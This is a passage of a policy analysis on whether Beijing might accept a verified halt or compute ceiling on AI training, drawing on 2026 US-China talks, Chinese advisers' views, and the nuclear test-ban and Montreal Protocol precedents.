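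Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, published by Xinhua, includes one sentence from Xi on AI, saying that the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI. Trump opposed global AI rules on the same trip, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), but said the next day that he and Xi would do some "joint guardrails".

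The one result Bessent named was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in decisions on major military operations that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The new agreement would not affect AI training.

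The November round of the dialogue apparently did not happen. The South China Morning Post noted that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not seem to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen, and by early December the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*).

Because Trump opposes global rules, Xi can call for human control of AI without having to say what China would give up for it.

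### What the advisers said in Hong Kong

The most detailed Chinese objections came from a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology on 2 December, two days after Amodei and Altman published their latest proposals. The South China Morning Post reported on the discussion, and Kanchwala and Faisal summarize its article.

Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not restrict AI "because of one concern or another". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

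Gong Ke, who heads a state-backed institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces, rather than powerful figures with vested interests, should set the pace of AI. He cited civil aviation as an example to follow, since its strict safety rules coexist with innovation. He also wanted mandatory incident reporting, and said China and the United States should agree on what counts as an AI accident before using their new channel.

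Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, was more cautious, warning that leading companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it.

Xue's warning is a problem for Gao's proposal. If developers cannot tell beforehand which model will rewrite its goals, a rule aimed only at such models would take effect after someone had built one. Regulators would need something they could measure before training starts, and the number of operations is one of the few candidates. Gong's comparison with aviation may also support stricter rules than he intended. Aviation regulators do not let a new airliner carry passengers until its maker has shown that it is safe, and in 2019 China was the first country to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. A similar rule for AI would put the burden of proof on developers, much as OpenAI's proposal would.

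Gao's exception also overlaps with Amodei's proposed wait before companies use a new model to improve later ones, since both concern AI that changes itself. Chinese developers would still resist an agreement on this. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

In these exchanges, Guo, Gao and Gong talked about development, fairness and American motives, and Xi's reported remarks were about risk and human control. Nobody cited money already spent on data centers, so the claim that stranded investment would make Beijing more opposed to a halt is an inference from who would lose money.

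Their silence is only weak evidence against the claim, because an official who defended the data centers would draw attention to projects that Xi has criticized. "Development" may also be a more respectable way to refer to the same interest. Gao's laboratory runs a large cluster of Huawei Ascend chips and has trained its own language models on it, so a strict halt would stop part of its work.

### Refusal or an opening

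This record could mean that Beijing will refuse any limit that slows growth. Asia Society's conclusion after the July conference was milder. It found that proposals based on the risk of losing control of AI were unlikely to gain support in China. It saw more promise in joint work against the misuse of AI in cyberattacks or in biological and chemical weapons, which Beijing could do without closing any training clusters.

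The other reading is that Beijing is becoming more open to an agreement. Xi's line on human control, Guo's remark about safeguards and the Qiushi article all support this reading, and the article appeared four months after the conference that Asia Society described. MIRI's draft treaty depends on such openness, since it needs China and the United States to lead together. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence, and thinks that such views can change quickly.

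Chinese officials and advisers have rejected a slowdown proposed by American companies, and the leader of one of those companies also wants to keep China behind. No government has offered a reciprocal limit with inspections, so Beijing has not had to respond to one. The September and December replies are therefore weaker evidence for the first reading than they seem.

Beijing has accepted a halt from a weaker position before, on nuclear testing. When it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000. China kept testing during the negotiations and finished its last test that July. It also pushed to make on-site inspections harder to order, and the parties agreed that an inspection would need 30 of 51 votes. China has never ratified the treaty, but it has announced no test since.

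That history suggests that Beijing can accept a permanent gap once it thinks it has enough for its own purposes. In AI it may not think so yet, which would explain why Huawei's chairman argued for speeding up first. "Enough" is also harder to define for AI than for warheads, because a country with a small nuclear arsenal can deter one with a much larger arsenal, while a weaker AI model may lose customers to a better one.

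### Terms Beijing might seek

If Beijing did negotiate, the interests of its companies and provinces suggest the following requests. No Chinese official has made any of them.

| Possible request | What it would protect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling near 10^26 operations | The largest Chinese runs, if they have reached about 3 × 10^25 | It would mainly bind American developers |
| Unrestricted inference | Most of the demand for Chinese chips | Reinforcement learning resembles inference |
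| Exemption of existing centers | Local centers that could lose their chips to monitored sites | Exempt clusters could train in secret |
| Time to adjust | Owners who have not yet recovered their costs | Developers could rush large runs before the deadline |
| Compensation | Chipmakers and owners of training clusters | Governments would have to agree on who pays and for what |

The ceiling would probably be the hardest term to settle. Bessent has said that American laboratories need to keep their lead, so Washington would resist a limit that stopped only American runs and would prefer a lower one. A ceiling of 10^25 would probably stop some Chinese runs too, and critics would accuse Beijing of agreeing to stay behind.

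Whether existing centers could be exempt depends on the ceiling on training compute. If Beijing asked for a cluster threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents instead of MIRI's 16, many local centers would be exempt. At 40 percent of peak speed, a cluster just below that threshold could perform 10^24 operations in about a month but would need most of a year for 10^25. Inspectors could tolerate such centers under a ceiling of 10^25 or 10^26, but the centers would undermine a ceiling of 10^24.

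Unrestricted inference would be the easiest request to grant, since nearly every design for a halt already allows it. Advance notice would also cost little, because owners would recover more of their investment before the limit began, but waiting several years would be risky if the danger is near.

Beijing would be very unlikely to accept a stop on new chips, given its policy of self-sufficiency. It might instead ask Washington to ease export controls in return for a limit on training. Selling China chips for inference would reduce the shortage there, but buyers could also use them for training, so Washington would want to monitor the data centers.

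### What the Multilateral Fund bought

Compensation helped bring China into the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and foam. China and India stayed out at first, arguing that rich countries had caused the damage and that poorer ones could not afford the substitutes.

In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund, paid for by industrialized countries. Its planned budget for the first three years was $160 million, or $240 million if China and India joined the protocol. Developing countries also got ten extra years to phase out CFCs. China joined in 1991. The protocol restricted trade with nonmembers, so the money was only part of the reason to join.

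In 1999 the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to end its CFC production in stages by 2010. The World Bank supervised the program, and the payments depended on China meeting yearly limits. China closed nearly all its remaining production in July 2007, two and a half years early. In 2013 the fund offered up to $385 million more to end production of HCFCs, the first substitutes for CFCs, by 2030.

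The 2013 agreement also required China to retire idle factories. This stops a plant from reopening when prices rise, although compensating its owner seems wasteful because the owner loses little when an idle plant closes. The same reasoning could apply to the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that earn no income on the estimate used here. Paying their owners to retire them would remove chips that someone might later gather for a hidden training run.

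The payments won over the producers that accepted them, but others could still profit by breaking the rules. Matt Rigby and colleagues found in 2019 that annual emissions of CFC-11, which China had stopped making legally, had risen by about 7,000 tonnes in eastern China after 2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei. Investigators found small foam makers using the gas because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities cracked down in 2018.

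A fund can also encourage the activity it is meant to end. Under a separate United Nations program, refrigerant plants in China and elsewhere earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product, and the credits were worth so much that some plants had reason to produce more of it. If a training halt paid owners by capacity, companies could buy old chips to claim the money, so the parties would need to count only chips owned before the negotiations became public.

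Foreign compensation would be less useful for AI than it was for CFCs, partly because the losses would be much larger. The middle estimate of owners' losses is 120 billion yuan (about $18 billion), more than 30 times what the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund promised China for ending CFC and HCFC production together. American legislators would be very unlikely to vote to send that much to the owners of Chinese data centers. Beijing could afford to compensate the owners itself, as its fund for steel and coal workers showed.

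China's objection is also different. Cost was a large part of its complaint about the Montreal Protocol in 1990, and funding resolved it. Chemical companies could also switch to making substitutes, and Chinese firms later became the largest producers of them. In 2026, China objects that a pause would protect the American lead, which paying data-center owners would not change. The closer parallel is the protocol's promise to transfer substitute technologies on fair terms. For AI, that might mean access to chips, safety methods or strong models, which Washington currently restricts or regards as an advantage to keep.

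### How much weight the investment carries

The best argument for taking the investment seriously starts with its growth. China's AI capacity more than tripled between June 2025 and September 2026, so each year of delay adds owners who would lose from a halt. Chinese companies have borrowed and sold shares to pay for the expansion while property, the old source of growth, is still weak. In the high estimate, a halt would cause a loss of about 410 billion yuan, which would quickly reach listed companies, state banks and city budgets. Leaders who say that development comes first might well hesitate to cause such a loss, even if they never mention data centers.

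The evidence for strategic motives is stronger. Chinese companies rejected a pause in early 2023, when the country had only a small part of its present AI capacity. More tellingly, the proposals Beijing dismissed in September 2026 were for pacing, which would leave training legal and strand almost no investment in China. Fear of stranded investment cannot explain that reaction, but suspicion that the United States was trying to stay ahead easily can.

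Beijing's chip policy supports the same conclusion. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that American licenses allow, because China was trying to build its own chip industry. Computing power was scarce in China at the time and the price of renting it was rising, so Chinese developers had good reason to want the chips. Bessent was defending American policy, and high prices may have put off some buyers. If he is right, Beijing has been willing to put its own companies at a disadvantage to become independent of American suppliers.

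The middle estimate of the loss is also small relative to China's economy, and Beijing accepted a faster and deeper collapse in the tutoring industry.

Sunk investment is therefore unlikely to decide whether Beijing joins a halt. It could still affect the terms, because owners and chipmakers would ask for a high ceiling, long notice and money, and officials could grant much of that without abandoning the agreement. If Xi believed a halt would lock in an American lead, he would probably refuse it even if no data center lost any income.

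An American offer of a verified ceiling of 10^26 operations would help distinguish the two motives, because it would strand almost no Chinese investment and would hold back American developers more than Chinese ones. If Beijing accepted that ceiling but refused one of 10^24, either motive could explain the refusal, since the lower ceiling would both hurt cluster owners and freeze the American lead. If it refused even 10^26, the more likely reasons would be distrust of inspectors or an expectation that Chinese companies will soon need larger runs.
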